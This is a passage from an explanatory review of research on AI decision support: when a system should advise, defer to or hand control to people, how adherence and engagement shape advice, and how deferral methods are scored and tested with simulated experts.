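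To estimate p, the system needs practice cases where mistakes do no harm. The person answers each one, states their confidence, and then accepts or rejects the advice. The estimate depends on both the person's confidence and the system's. But when the system decides whether to advise, it estimates q from the case alone, so like the greedy rule of Jarrett and colleagues, it doesn't treat a skilled person's answer as evidence.

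Wolczynski and colleagues built an adviser called TeamRules on this principle and tested it only on simulated people, using data on heart disease, loans and staff departures. In one heart disease test, the simulated doctor was right 83% of the time and a standard model 78%. Giving the standard model's advice on every case made the results worse, even when there was no penalty for contradicting the doctor. TeamRules improved the doctor's results or left them no worse. The simulated people accepted advice according to formulas based on earlier research, so these tests can't show whether real doctors would respond the same way.

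Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested selective advice on 1,096 people recruited online. Each participant read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to break the terms of pretrial release. For each defendant, participants made a first estimate alone and could revise it if they then saw an algorithm's estimate.

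The policy for showing advice was trained on 6,250 estimates by 250 earlier participants. It used the case, the algorithm's estimate and the person's own estimate to predict when the algorithm would be more accurate than the person. Everyone had the same policy, but its decisions depended on the estimate each person had just given.

| When participants saw advice | Score (1 minus squared error) | Advice adopted exactly |
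|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when the algorithm was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The last row relies on knowing the outcome in advance, so it shows the most that better timing could achieve. The learned policy was right about whether to advise in 74% of cases, and it improved on constant advice by a significant but small amount.

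The learned policy also changed which errors people made. With a cut-off of 30% risk, people who always saw advice rated 38% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high-risk, compared with 23% under the learned policy. But the share of violators rated as low-risk rose from 42% to 51% under the learned policy. A court that cares most about missed violations might prefer to always show advice.

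### Learning what helps one person

TeamRules needs practice data from each person, and Noti and Chen's policy needs data from many people. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about the person and learns as that person works. Modiste treats each form of support as an arm (a possible action) of a contextual bandit. The forms might be no support, a model's prediction, or the consensus of other people.

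For each new case, Modiste estimates this person's probability of error with each form of support, starting from 50% for all forms. It then shows the form with the lowest estimate, after an adjustment that favors forms with less certain estimates. The person decides, and Modiste updates its estimates using the bandit feedback on that decision.

Bhatt and colleagues tried two ways of estimating a person's probability of error. LinUCB assumes that this probability is a linear function of the case's features. The nearest-neighbour version finds the most similar earlier cases and averages the person's errors on them. If someone made one error on five similar images with the model's prediction and three on five without it, the estimated error rates are 20% and 60%.

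They first ran simulations based on the error rates of 20 real participants. When the best form of support varied with the kind of case, the nearest-neighbour version came within 8 percentage points of the lowest possible error rate on images and within 5 on written questions. A policy based on a majority vote of ten earlier learned policies was 15 points away on images and 12 on written questions. When all forms of support worked equally well for a person, personalising made no difference.

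The study with real users had 80 participants. Thirty each classified 100 images of animals with no support, a model's prediction or a consensus of other annotators. The other 50 each answered 60 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, either alone or with answers from a language model, text-davinci-003. Bhatt and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of the two versions of Modiste, to the majority-vote policy or to a single fixed form of support. Each group had five people for images and ten for questions. After each answer, participants found out whether they and any support they had seen were right.

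On images, the nearest-neighbour version of Modiste had a significantly lower error rate than every alternative. But Bhatt and colleagues had set up the task so that, for every participant, the model was reliable on deer and cats and the consensus was reliable on horses and frogs. The best policy was therefore probably similar for everyone. The result shows that Modiste can learn a good policy within 100 images, but it is weak evidence that different people need different support.

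On the questions, people could differ naturally in what they knew. Both versions of Modiste did better than no support, but on average neither did better than always showing the language model's answer, because most participants did better with the language model. Modiste did learn to withhold the answer on mathematics, the language model's weakest topic, from some people who were good at the subject. Current language models are far more accurate on such questions, so always showing the answer would now be harder to beat.

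Sixty questions are also very few for learning what helps one person. If Modiste divided them evenly among four topics and two forms of support, it would have seven or eight answers for each combination. With error rates around 30%, the difference between the two forms on a given topic would have to be nearly 50 percentage points to exceed two standard errors. A system that started from what worked for earlier users and then adjusted to the individual might need fewer answers.

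Bhatt and colleagues report expected loss, here the average error rate, instead of regret. To calculate regret, they would need to know the best policy for each new person, and hence how that person would have done with every form of support. They measured the error rate over the last ten cases, so it leaves out errors people made during most of the learning.

### Effects on skill and engagement

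Whether people accept advice can depend on how often they get it. Noti and Chen showed some participants advice at random, and those who happened to see it less often were more likely to adopt it (correlation −0.23). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. It may partly explain why people who always saw advice adopted it so rarely, although the groups differed in other ways too.

Constant advice also led people to copy the algorithm. Without advice, participants gave 10.5% of defendants a risk of zero, and they were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped choosing zero, even in the initial estimates they made alone. Under the learned policy, people still chose zero 11% of the time.

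*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how withholding advice affects people's response to later advice. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions and received AI advice on either all of them or only some. The system withheld advice at random but told participants that it advised selectively. Its advice was equally good in both groups, so better advice can't explain any difference between them.

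Self-described experts accepted more of the advice when the system withheld some of it, while other people tended to accept less. When the advice was constant, the self-described experts became less willing to accept it as the session went on. Selective advice reduced this decline. The researchers attribute the experts' response to the effort of repeatedly comparing advice with their own judgement. In the rule p(2q − 1) > α, the acceptance probability p would therefore change with how often the system advises, and in different directions for different people.

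*When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) builds a planning model around a similar idea. Engagement is the probability that a person follows the system's advice. In the main simulation, each piece of advice that the person didn't need reduces engagement by 30%, so five in a row reduce it from 100% to 17%. Engagement rises when advice prevents an error or when the person makes one. The system compares the benefit of advising now with its effect on later cases.

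In a simulation of 100 decisions, the person was always right on familiar cases and right 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones. The planned policy gave no advice on familiar cases, so the person was still paying attention when an unfamiliar one came up. This led to 91% correct decisions, compared with 85% for constant advice and 77% for no advice. In another set of simulations, people were right on at most 80% of familiar cases, and the best plan was to advise every time.

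The study had no human participants. Its model assumes that the AI system is never wrong and that withholding advice never lowers engagement. The finance experiment casts doubt on the second assumption for people who don't see themselves as experts.

Short-term accuracy can also conflict with building skill. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used data from 142 people to train separate policies for accuracy and for learning. Participants chose exercise plans for fictional people. For each choice, the policy could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. Which help it gave depended partly on how much the participant enjoyed effortful thinking.

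In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, policies trained for accuracy led to more accurate decisions than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. These policies often gave no help when the AI's recommendation was wrong. However, Buçinca and colleagues included whether each recommendation was right in the policies' input, which a deployed system couldn't do. The improvement therefore shows what withholding advice could achieve if every AI error could be identified.

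Skill was harder to improve. In the first experiment, among people who enjoyed effortful thinking less, those who had used the policy trained for learning did better on later questions without help than those who had used the policy trained for accuracy. The second experiment found no significant difference between those policies. In that experiment, this group learned more when shown only explanations than when also shown recommendations, but with explanations alone they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. Participants took the final test at the end of a short online session, so neither experiment shows whether doctors would lose or gain skill over years of use.

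### Leaving advice available on request

Withholding a prediction can seem paternalistic, since the system controls what a responsible professional can see. It may also be hard to defend legally. If a patient came to harm, a hospital would have to explain why it hid a correct prediction from the doctor. Bhatt and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act calls for clarity on when to "decide not to use" an AI system. But the Act gives that choice to the person overseeing the system, so it doesn't clearly allow the system to hide its output from that person.

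One option is to withhold advice unless people ask for it. Giacchetta and colleagues compared advice that people requested with advice that a learned policy chose to show, in two studies with a total of 545 participants. Both groups could see advice on at most 6 or 14 of 20 cases. On noisy images, accuracy was 80% when the policy chose and 77% when people did. Accuracy on emails did not differ significantly. People followed 96% of the email advice they requested and 85% of the email advice the policy chose to show.

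For people who rarely ask for advice, making it available only on request is close to withholding it, even when it would have helped. When Buçinca and colleagues put advice behind a button, people who enjoyed effortful thinking opened it 52% of the time and the others 21%. For the second group, the policy trained for accuracy sometimes offered the button when the AI was wrong, probably because these people were unlikely to press it.

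## What changes when each decision affects the next?

Most of the methods so far treat cases as separate, so a mistake with one patient doesn't change what the next one needs. But in a course of treatment, each choice affects the patient's later condition.

The standard model for decisions that affect later ones is a Markov decision process. At each step, the current state, such as the patient's condition, and the chosen action determine the immediate loss and the probabilities of the next state. The aim is to find the policy with the lowest expected total loss over all steps. The length of a review queue is also a state, since every deferral adds to it.

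### Handing over early

Suppose a model treats a patient over two visits and can defer to a doctor at either visit, with a penalty of 0.1 each time. At the first visit the patient is stable, and no choice does any harm that day. But the model's choice leads to a crisis by the second visit 50% of the time, and the doctor's choice does so 10% of the time. In a crisis, treatment fails 60% of the time if the model chooses it and 40% if the doctor does. A failure carries a penalty of 1, and patients without a crisis recover whoever treats them.

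| When the doctor takes over | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| Only in a crisis | 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.25 |
| Only at the first visit | 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.16 |
| At the first visit and in a crisis | 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.15 |

A rule that defers when the model is most uncertain does so only at the crisis. A rule based only on immediate loss does the same, because the first visit has no immediate loss. Both rules result in a loss of 0.25, although deferring at the first visit as well would prevent most of the crises.

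Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, turn this reasoning into a rule for longer treatments. At each step, their method compares deferring now with letting the model act and reconsidering one step later. It defers if

P(value if the model acts now < value if the expert acts now − c) > τ,

where c is the cost of deferring and τ is a safety threshold. Both values allow for later deferrals, so the method works backwards from the last step. In the example, it would first find that deferring is better in a crisis (a loss of 0.5 against 0.6), and then that deferring is better at the first visit too (0.15 against 0.25). The probability reflects uncertainty about how patients respond to treatment. The method draws many possible descriptions of those responses that fit past records, and counts how often deferring comes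 out ahead.

In a simulated test with 15 steps, every state gave a reward of 1 except one bad state, which gave −5. The model's errors in three earlier states made the bad state more likely. The method deferred in those three states, while the reward was still 1. With no penalty for deferring, a version that considered only the next reward did not defer until it reached the bad state.

The full method scored 8.0 on average while deferring on 51% of steps, compared with 5.5 for the expert alone and −1.8 for the model alone. The short-sighted version scored 5.6 at best, when it deferred on every step. On a diabetes simulator, where the effects of insulin show quickly, the two versions scored almost the same (36.9 and 36.8). Looking ahead seems to matter mainly when harm is delayed.

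This method never experiments on patients, so it learns about treatment only from records of what clinicians decided and what followed. Joshi and colleagues assume that after a deferral, clinicians will act as they did in the records. The method also needs the recorded state to include whatever influenced both the clinicians' choices and the outcomes. If doctors gave a strong drug mainly to frail patients and the records left out frailty, the drug would look harmful. And if clinicians rarely chose what the model would choose, the records contain little evidence about how the model's choices would turn out.

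The definition of the expert matters a great deal in a test on records of 32,960 people with HIV, where the "expert" was a drug regimen from guidelines or clinical collaborators rather than a doctor considering each patient. The method's estimated value was well above the expert regimen's in one case study (8.8 against 5.6), but in the other the difference was within the margin of error (14.8 against 14.1).

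Another approach is to stop as soon as past data no longer determine what to do. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a system that imitates an expert in a new environment, such as a car trained on dry roads and then driven in snow. The system has records of the expert's situations and actions in the old environment, but only the situations in the new one. It follows one policy that fits all the demonstrations and compares it with a small set of others that fit equally well. It stops at the first step where any of them would choose a different action.

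This limits both how often the system stops in the old environment and how much worse than the expert it does in the new one before stopping. The limits don't grow with the number of steps, except through the largest possible total cost and the number of candidate policies. But they are only useful with a lot of data. With 1,000 candidate policies, 95% confidence and a million demonstrations of each kind, both limits are about 10%, the second as a share of the largest possible cost. With 10,000 demonstrations of each kind, they are about 100% and guarantee nothing. The analysis also ignores what happens after the system stops, including how the car gets out of the snow.

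### Learning who should be in control

Both of those methods learn before deployment. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, let the mediator learn as it goes. At every step, it gives control to a human or a machine, and it tries to minimise

Σ [ c′(sₜ, aₜ) + c_c(dₜ) + c_x(dₜ, dₜ₋₁) ].

Here sₜ is the state, aₜ is the action and dₜ is the person or machine in control. The first term is the cost of the outcome, such as hitting an obstacle. The second is the cost of using dₜ, and the third is the cost of switching control, since taking over demands attention.

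Because of the switching cost, the best choice depends on who already has control. Suppose one step remains, and a human driver would reduce the expected damage by 0.5. Human control costs 0.2 and a switch costs 0.4. If the machine is driving, it should continue, because bringing in the human would cost 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 reduction in damage. If the human is already driving, the human should continue, because that costs only 0.2.

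The process has two layers. The choice of driver determines how likely each steering action is, and the action determines how likely each next state is. A general-purpose algorithm would merge the layers and learn separately what happens under each driver. A mediator that keeps the layers apart can learn the effects of a left turn from every left turn, whichever driver made it.

The algorithm, UCRL2-MC, keeps a confidence set for each driver's behaviour in each state, and another for what follows each action. A confidence set contains all the probabilities that are plausible given the data, and its width shrinks like 1/√n after n observations. Before each drive, the algorithm does the following:

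1. It assumes the most favourable probabilities that the confidence sets allow.
2. It works backwards from the last step to find the best switching policy under those probabilities.
3. It uses that policy for the whole drive, then updates the sets with what it observed.

With high probability, regret against the best switching policy is at most on the order of

L·|S|·√(|A|·T) + L·√(|A|·|S|·|D|·T),

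leaving out logarithms. L is the number of steps per drive, T is the total number of steps, and |S|, |A| and |D| are the numbers of states, actions and drivers.

In the simulations, a car moved along a three-lane road for ten steps. The penalty was 2 for driving over grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting another car. The machine had trained on roads without traffic and was nearly perfect there. The simulated human misjudged the penalty for each lane by a random amount but did better than the machine in traffic. The mediator learned to use the machine on quiet roads and the human on busy ones, and its regret grew sublinearly over 20,000 drives.

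Each driver alone had linear regret, as expected, because neither learns and the comparison policy uses whichever is better at the time. UCRL2, the general-purpose algorithm on which UCRL2-MC builds, is a more demanding comparison, and the two performed about equally well for a single human and machine.

Separating the layers helped when ten human drivers each shared control with the same machine. What the algorithm learned about the road from one human-machine pair applied to all ten, and UCRL2-MC had much lower regret than ten separate copies of UCRL2. With about 1,875 states, three actions and two drivers per pair, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound for UCRL2-MC is about a quarter higher than UCRL2's for one pair but less than half of UCRL2's for ten.

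These bounds are very loose. For the 20,000 drives, the first term alone is about 14.5 million, while hitting a car at every step would give a total penalty of 2 million. The simulation also lets the car drive on after a collision, so the mediator can learn from crashes. And Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume that switching doesn't change how anyone drives, which they acknowledge is often false for people. A driver who has been watching the scenery may drive worse than usual in the first seconds after taking over, which may be when good driving matters most.

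### When people follow advice only sometimes

If the person keeps control throughout, the mediator can only advise. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71% of the time. In their model, a person follows the advice at each step with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway:

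what happens = θ · advice + (1 − θ) · usual practice.

Suppose a doctor's usual treatment works for 70% of patients. A new drug works for 90% if the doctor adjusts the dose correctly at the second visit, and for 20% otherwise. Without advice, the doctor never starts the new drug and wouldn't know how to adjust the dose. The best decisions are to start the new drug and then adjust the dose correctly.

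If the doctor follows each piece of advice 60% of the time, 60% of patients start the new drug, and 60% of those get the right adjustment. The drug therefore works for 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62% of the patients who start it. The other 40% of patients get the usual treatment, which works for 70% of them. In total, 0.6 × 62% + 0.4 × 70% ≈ 65% of patients recover, fewer than if the system had given no advice. The system should recommend the new drug only if the doctor follows its advice more than 5/7 of the time, or about 71%.

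The advice fails because it leads the doctor into a situation they handle badly alone. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, advice designed for perfect adherence can do worse than usual practice by an arbitrarily large amount. Advice that accounts for the adherence level never does worse than usual practice, because the system can always recommend what the person would do anyway.

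Finding the best advice for a person who follows recommendations with probability θ is no harder than solving an ordinary Markov decision process. For each recommendation, the system replaces the action's effects with a mixture of those effects (weight θ) and the effects of the person's usual practice (weight 1 − θ). If θ is only a lower limit, the same advice gives the best guaranteed result. For example, if adherence could be anywhere from 60% to 100% and vary from step to step, the system can give the best advice for exactly 60%.

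None of this applies when cases are independent. If the action doesn't affect the next state, low adherence makes advice less useful, but the best action is still the best one to recommend. In TeamRules, adherence mattered for such cases only because each contradiction carried a penalty.

How much adherence matters also depends on what people do without advice. In a simulated problem about when to repair a worn machine, ignoring adherence reduced the total return by up to 13.3% when the operator's habit was never to repair it, but did no harm if adherence was at least 88%. When the operator's habit was to repair the machine once it broke, the largest loss was 4.0%.

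People can also respond to advice without following it exactly. A driver given a target acceleration, for example, may choose a somewhat lower one. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) models compliance as the probability of each action the person might take, given the recommendation and the circumstances. This is more realistic than a single adherence level, but it requires estimating many more probabilities.

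### Learning adherence and when to stay silent

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets adherence depend on the situation and the advice, and the system learns it while advising. The system can also give no advice, in which case the person follows their usual policy. The paper's first algorithm, UCB-AD, is given how actions affect the state and what the person usually does, but must learn how often they follow advice. Its initial estimate is that people always follow advice. Before each episode of H steps, it computes the best advice under its current estimates. After the episode, it updates an upper confidence bound on adherence for each combination of situation and advice.

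Optimism works here because higher adherence never lowers the best achievable reward, and because the algorithm observes when people ignore its advice. In the clinic, the mediator got no such feedback when it accepted a wrong diagnosis.

With high probability, the advice falls more than ε short of the best possible total reward in at most on the order of

H²S²A/ε²

episodes, ignoring logarithms, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. A comparable general-purpose algorithm needs H times as many. The bound is still huge. One test used a game like Flappy Bird, in which a simulated player steers a bird past walls and collects stars. With 140 positions, three actions and about 20 moves, the bound for coming within one star of the best score is about 24 million games. In the simulations, UCB-AD did have lower regret than EULER, a leading general-purpose algorithm.

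A second algorithm starts with no information about the environment or the person's habits. After exploring, it can compute near-optimal advice for any penalty β on advising. It advises only where giving the best advice from then on would raise the expected reward by at least β compared with giving none from then on. A user can also limit the amount of advice, for example to three pieces per game. The number of exploratory episodes grows like H⁵SA/ε², and the full theorem adds roughly another factor of S when there are many states.

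With a penalty of 0.3, the system mostly withheld advice from a star-collecting player where there were few walls and from a cautious player where there were many. The simulated players followed most advice at a fixed rate of 90%, however often they received it.

Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, drop that last assumption. Their setting is an app that recommends at most one activity per day to a patient with a chronic condition. Each patient has a level of engagement x, and follows a recommendation with probability σ(x + μ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and μ depends on the activity. The next day's engagement is

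a·x + b·(1 if the app made a recommendation) + c·(1 if the patient followed it) + noise.

Suppose x is 1, μ is 0, a is 0.8, b is −0.5 and c is 0.3. The negative b means that recommendations are a burden, and the positive c means that following them builds a habit. The patient follows today's recommendation with probability 73%. Leaving out the noise, tomorrow's probability is 65% if they follow it, 57% if they ignore it and 69% if the app makes no recommendation today. Patients have different values of a, b and c, and the app has to learn them.

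The algorithm, UCB-BOLD, adds a bonus to the estimated reward of recommendations whose effects are still uncertain, then plans ahead. Its regret bound grows like √T, where T is the number of days, but also depends heavily on how much future rewards count. With three activities and a discount of 5% per day, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound guarantees nothing until after about four million days.

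Pulick and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic patients based on data from a trial that encouraged office workers to sit less. In the worst runs, its average regret was a third to a half of the next best method's. For some types of patient, simple rules that didn't plan ahead worked well enough. The method also assumes that daily questionnaires measure engagement exactly, but patients who are losing interest may be the first to stop filling them in.

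### Narrowing the choices

People who receive advice have to judge when to follow it. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for this judgment by having an AI agent remove some of the options. The person must then choose from the rest.

The agent scores every action, and the system rescales the scores so that the best action has 1 and the worst has 0. The system then adds a small random boost to every score except the best, and the person chooses among the actions that score within ε of the best. If three actions score 1, 0.95 and 0.70 before the boost and ε is 0.1, the person will almost always choose between the first two. When ε is 1, the person can take any action, and when ε is near 0, they can usually take only the highest-scoring one.

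A bandit algorithm searches for the best value of ε. The random boost ensures that a small change in ε has a limited effect on the average reward, so results for one value help estimate the reward for nearby values. The algorithm divides the range from 0 to 1 into two intervals and has people complete the task several times with ε set to the midpoint of each. It then drops any interval whose average reward is too far below the best, halves the others and repeats with more trials per interval. After n trials, the chosen value falls short of the best by at most on the order of n^(−1/(d+β)). The number d is larger when good values of ε are more spread out, and β controls how quickly the number of trials per interval rises. With d = 1 and β = 2, halving the shortfall takes eight times as many trials.

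Straitouri and colleagues tested the system on 1,600 people recruited online, who each played ten rounds of a wildfire game on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out the fire on one burning tile, and the other fires could spread to neighbouring tiles. Tiles outside the permitted set appeared faded, and players couldn't select them. The score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end. The games used different values of ε, including 1, which left players unrestricted. The AI agent, a neural network trained on the game, also played alone.

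The agent did much better than unrestricted players. When players' choices were restricted using the best value of ε, close to 0.1, their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of unrestricted players and 2.31% higher than the agent's. Both differences were statistically significant. The reward is roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so restricted players lost about 30% fewer tiles than unrestricted players and about 2% fewer than the agent. If the agent lost 40 tiles in a game, restricted players would lose about 39.

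This is complementarity, since the players and the agent did better together than either did alone. But most of the gain over unrestricted players came from ruling out moves that the agent rated as bad, which the agent could have avoided by itself. The 2.31% may also be somewhat too high, because it is the best result from about 40 values of ε, and the best of many noisy averages tends to be partly lucky. The players saw the same board as the agent, so they probably contributed better judgement between moves that the agent rated as nearly equal. A doctor who has examined the patient might contribute more, because the examination can reveal information that the algorithm lacks.

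Straitouri and colleagues ran the bandit algorithm only after the study, on the recorded results, where it found the best value of ε in fewer trials than a method that tested 100 values equally often. One of the runs they show used 30,000 trials, nearly twice the 16,000 games people had played. The algorithm also needs a limit on how steeply the average reward can change with ε. They assumed a limit of 150, but the limit proven for this game is above 1.5 million. With the proven limit, the algorithm could not have ruled out any values within those trials.

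The system uses one value of ε for every player and every situation, unlike Modiste, which learned what helped each person. A skilled player might do better with more freedom, and anyone might need more when the agent faces an unfamiliar situation. Setting ε too low would also do more harm in a clinic than in a game. If the agent scores the right treatment poorly, the doctor cannot choose it, however good their reasons. Letting the doctor override the restriction would solve that, but the doctor would again have to judge when to trust the system.

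## How is a mediator scored, and what do simulated people leave out?

Most of the results so far come from simulations, so they depend on how researchers score the mediator and simulate the people around it. Either choice can change which mediator looks best.

### What each measure leaves out

Total cost puts errors, requests and overrides on one scale, which makes it the most complete measure. But someone has to set the prices, and two mediators can swap places when a price changes. Suppose mediator A asks the expert about 100 of 1,000 patients and leaves 120 errors, while mediator B asks about 400 and leaves 30. If an error costs 1 and neither mediator overrides anyone, these are the total costs:

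| Request cost | Mediator A | Mediator B | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 130 | 70 | B |
| 0.2 | 140 | 110 | B |
| 0.3 | 150 | 150 | Tie |
| 0.4 | 160 | 190 | A |
| 0.6 | 180 | 270 | A |

Mediator B's 300 extra requests prevent 90 errors, or 0.3 errors per request, so they are worthwhile only if a request is less than 0.3 times as bad as an error. Ranking the mediators by regret gives the same order as ranking them by total loss, because regret subtracts the same comparison policy's loss from both.

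The table assumes that neither mediator changes its behaviour when the request fee changes. A mediator that takes the fee into account would ask less as it rose, so a fairer test reruns every method at each fee. Montreuil and colleagues did this with six consultation fees on the Jena weather data. At the lowest fee, the confidence-bound method SleepingLinUCB had a lower cost than the Thompson sampling method LinTS (4.03 against 4.12). At three times that fee, LinTS was better (4.17 against 4.28). Their own algorithm's lead over the next best method shrank from 7.7% at the lowest fee to 0.2% at the highest.

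They also chose new settings for each method at each fee. A clinic may be unable to do that when its senior doctors suddenly become busier. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, test this situation by training one model of how people and AI perform together, then changing only the fee in the final calculation. In a test on chest X-rays, their system consulted a radiologist on 94% of images for one type of abnormality when there was no fee, 54% at a fee of 0.02, and none at 0.10.

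A total can also treat very different errors as equal, a problem that Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2024) say deferral research has neglected. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) presents a synthetic dataset about fraudulent bank account applications, and counts one missed fraud as much as about 19 honest applicants turned away. It also reports how evenly false alarms fall on younger and older applicants, which the total does not show. When the system could defer half the cases to a mixed team of analysts, one age group's false-alarm rate was 29% of the other's under the method with the lowest loss, compared with about 36% under a fairer method with a slightly higher loss.

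Reporting accuracy at a given deferral rate avoids having to decide how heavily to penalize each deferral. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (2022) does this. Its algorithm diagnosed about as well as earlier ones while deferring fewer patients, and did better the more it deferred. Whether more deferral helps depends on who receives the cases. In one FiFAR test where the analysts relied heavily on the model's score, raising the maximum deferral rate from 20% to 50% increased the loss from 873 to 900 under one way of assigning cases.

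Counting each kind of mistake helps to explain a total, but the counts can overlap. Jarrett and colleagues count wrong acceptances, unneeded overrides and failures to ask. If the junior and the model are both wrong and the mediator accepts, the same patient counts as both a wrong acceptance and a failure to ask. On the telescope data, which has only two possible answers, UMPIRE averaged 112 of each, so the second count added little information. None of the three counts includes needless requests.

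An average waiting time can hide a few very long waits. If 90 deferred patients see a doctor immediately and ten wait 20 days, the average is two days. A mediator can also cut waiting to zero by deferring nobody, so waiting times mean little without a count of the errors on the cases it didn't defer.

None of these measures shows whether people are getting better at using the system. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (2026) proposes tracking reliance, safety signals and learning over time alongside outcomes, using records of how people interact with the AI.

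### Fair comparisons

Researchers can test whether a mediator asks about the right cases by comparing it with one that asks equally often but at random, as with UMPIRE and its matched mediator. If the mediator learns, both must also ask with similar timing, because an earlier label can improve more predictions. This comparison can't show whether the mediator asks at a sensible rate, since both ask at the same rate.

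To show whether choosing case by case is worthwhile, Gao and colleagues compare their system with the best single policy, such as always using the AI. In a simulated test on judging paintings, with a consultation cost of 0.2, their system and always using the AI both scored 0.777 after costs, while always consulting a person scored 0.568. The system's whole gain over always consulting a person therefore came from not consulting anyone.

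Gao and colleagues tested their system on house prices. It could use a person's first estimate or either of two AI estimates, or it could show the person AI advice and ask for a revised estimate. The best single option had an average error of 13.4%, and the learned policy reduced this to 10.5% in simulation. Showing whether the revisions helped required another baseline, a policy that couldn't ask for them. When Gao and colleagues tested this on recorded responses, the average error was 10.6% with or without revisions. The improvement therefore came from choosing among estimates that were already available, and asking for revisions added no measurable benefit.

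A fair comparison also gives every method the same information. If one method sees all the experts' answers and another sees only the answer it paid for, the first may win even with a worse rule. Montreuil and colleagues gave all their methods the same fees, experts and feedback. They tried 256 settings for each method on one part of the data and reported costs on another. Without equal tuning, a new method may win only because its inventors spent longer adjusting it.

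Regret is also hard to measure because the perfect comparison policy is usually unknown. Jarrett and colleagues approximated it by training a model on the full dataset in advance. An error in this approximation shifts every mediator's regret by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it can affect whether regret seems to level off. Suppose the approximate policy's average loss per patient is 0.02 higher than that of the true best policy. Over 2,000 patients, this lowers every regret figure by 40, and a mediator whose true regret is 0.02 per patient appears to have none. The approximation can also be too good if the model has fitted chance patterns in the data that no mediator could have predicted.

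### How researchers simulate people

Testing deferral takes many human decisions. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, point out that methods often require a human prediction for every case, as well as correct labels that don't come from the same people. If a doctor's diagnosis is also used as the label, the doctor will always be scored as correct.

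Few records meet these conditions. In 2023 Alves and colleagues knew of only two public datasets of real decisions suitable for testing deferral to several experts. In one, 22 experts assessed 4,374 chest X-rays. In the other, 170 people labelled 1,471 tweets, with each person labelling about 87.

The simplest way to simulate a person is to corrupt the correct label at random. Jarrett and colleagues simulated the junior clinician this way, so the junior was as likely to be wrong about an obvious case as about a confusing one. This makes the junior's errors independent of the model's, which matters because a mediator relies on agreement between the junior and the model.

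Suppose there are two possible answers to each case, and the junior and the model are each wrong on 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of cases, and about 6% of those shared answers are wrong. If they tend to err on the same cases, they might both be wrong on 12% of cases. They would then agree on 84%, and about 14% of the shared answers would be wrong. A test that simulates the junior by corrupting answers at random would therefore make accepting shared answers look more than twice as safe as it is.

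Mozannar and Sontag let expertise vary by class, simulating an expert who was perfect on some kinds of image and guessed on the rest. Alves and colleagues object that such an expert is too easy to learn, because its accuracy depends on a single feature. Madras and colleagues instead trained a second classifier to act as the expert and gave it extra information. Alves and colleagues see the opposite risk here from that of random corruption, because the two classifiers use the same algorithm and much of the same data and so may agree too often.

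FiFAR makes each analyst's errors depend on many details of the application:

P(false alarm) = σ(β₀ − αz) and P(missed fraud) = σ(β₁ + αz)

As before, σ is an S-shaped function that gives a probability. The number z combines the application's features and a fraud model's score, using weights specific to that analyst. β₀ and β₁ set the basic error rates, and α sets how much those rates vary from case to case. For applications where αz is 1, an analyst whose β₀ and β₁ are both −2 raises a false alarm on 5% of the honest ones and misses 27% of the fraudulent ones. Where αz is −1, the two rates swap.

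The dataset contains 50 of these analysts in four groups. Standard analysts use about twelve features and the model's score, "sparse" analysts use fewer features, "agreeing" analysts follow the score closely, and "unfair" analysts wrongly reject older applicants more often. Alves and colleagues compared three ways of assigning cases to them. One picks an analyst at random, while the other two use predictions of each analyst's errors. These are the losses when the system can defer up to half of each batch of 5,000 cases, compared with 918 for the model alone:

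| Analysts | Random analyst | Best available analyst, case by case | Best assignment for the whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 731 | 757 | 777 |
| Agreeing | 814 | 905 | 784 |
| Sparse | 764 | 758 | 737 |
| Unfair | 712 | 712 | 682 |

Assigning cases at random worked best with standard analysts, while planning the whole batch worked best with the other three groups, perhaps because those groups' errors were easier to predict. A researcher who had simulated only one group could have reached the wrong conclusion about the others.

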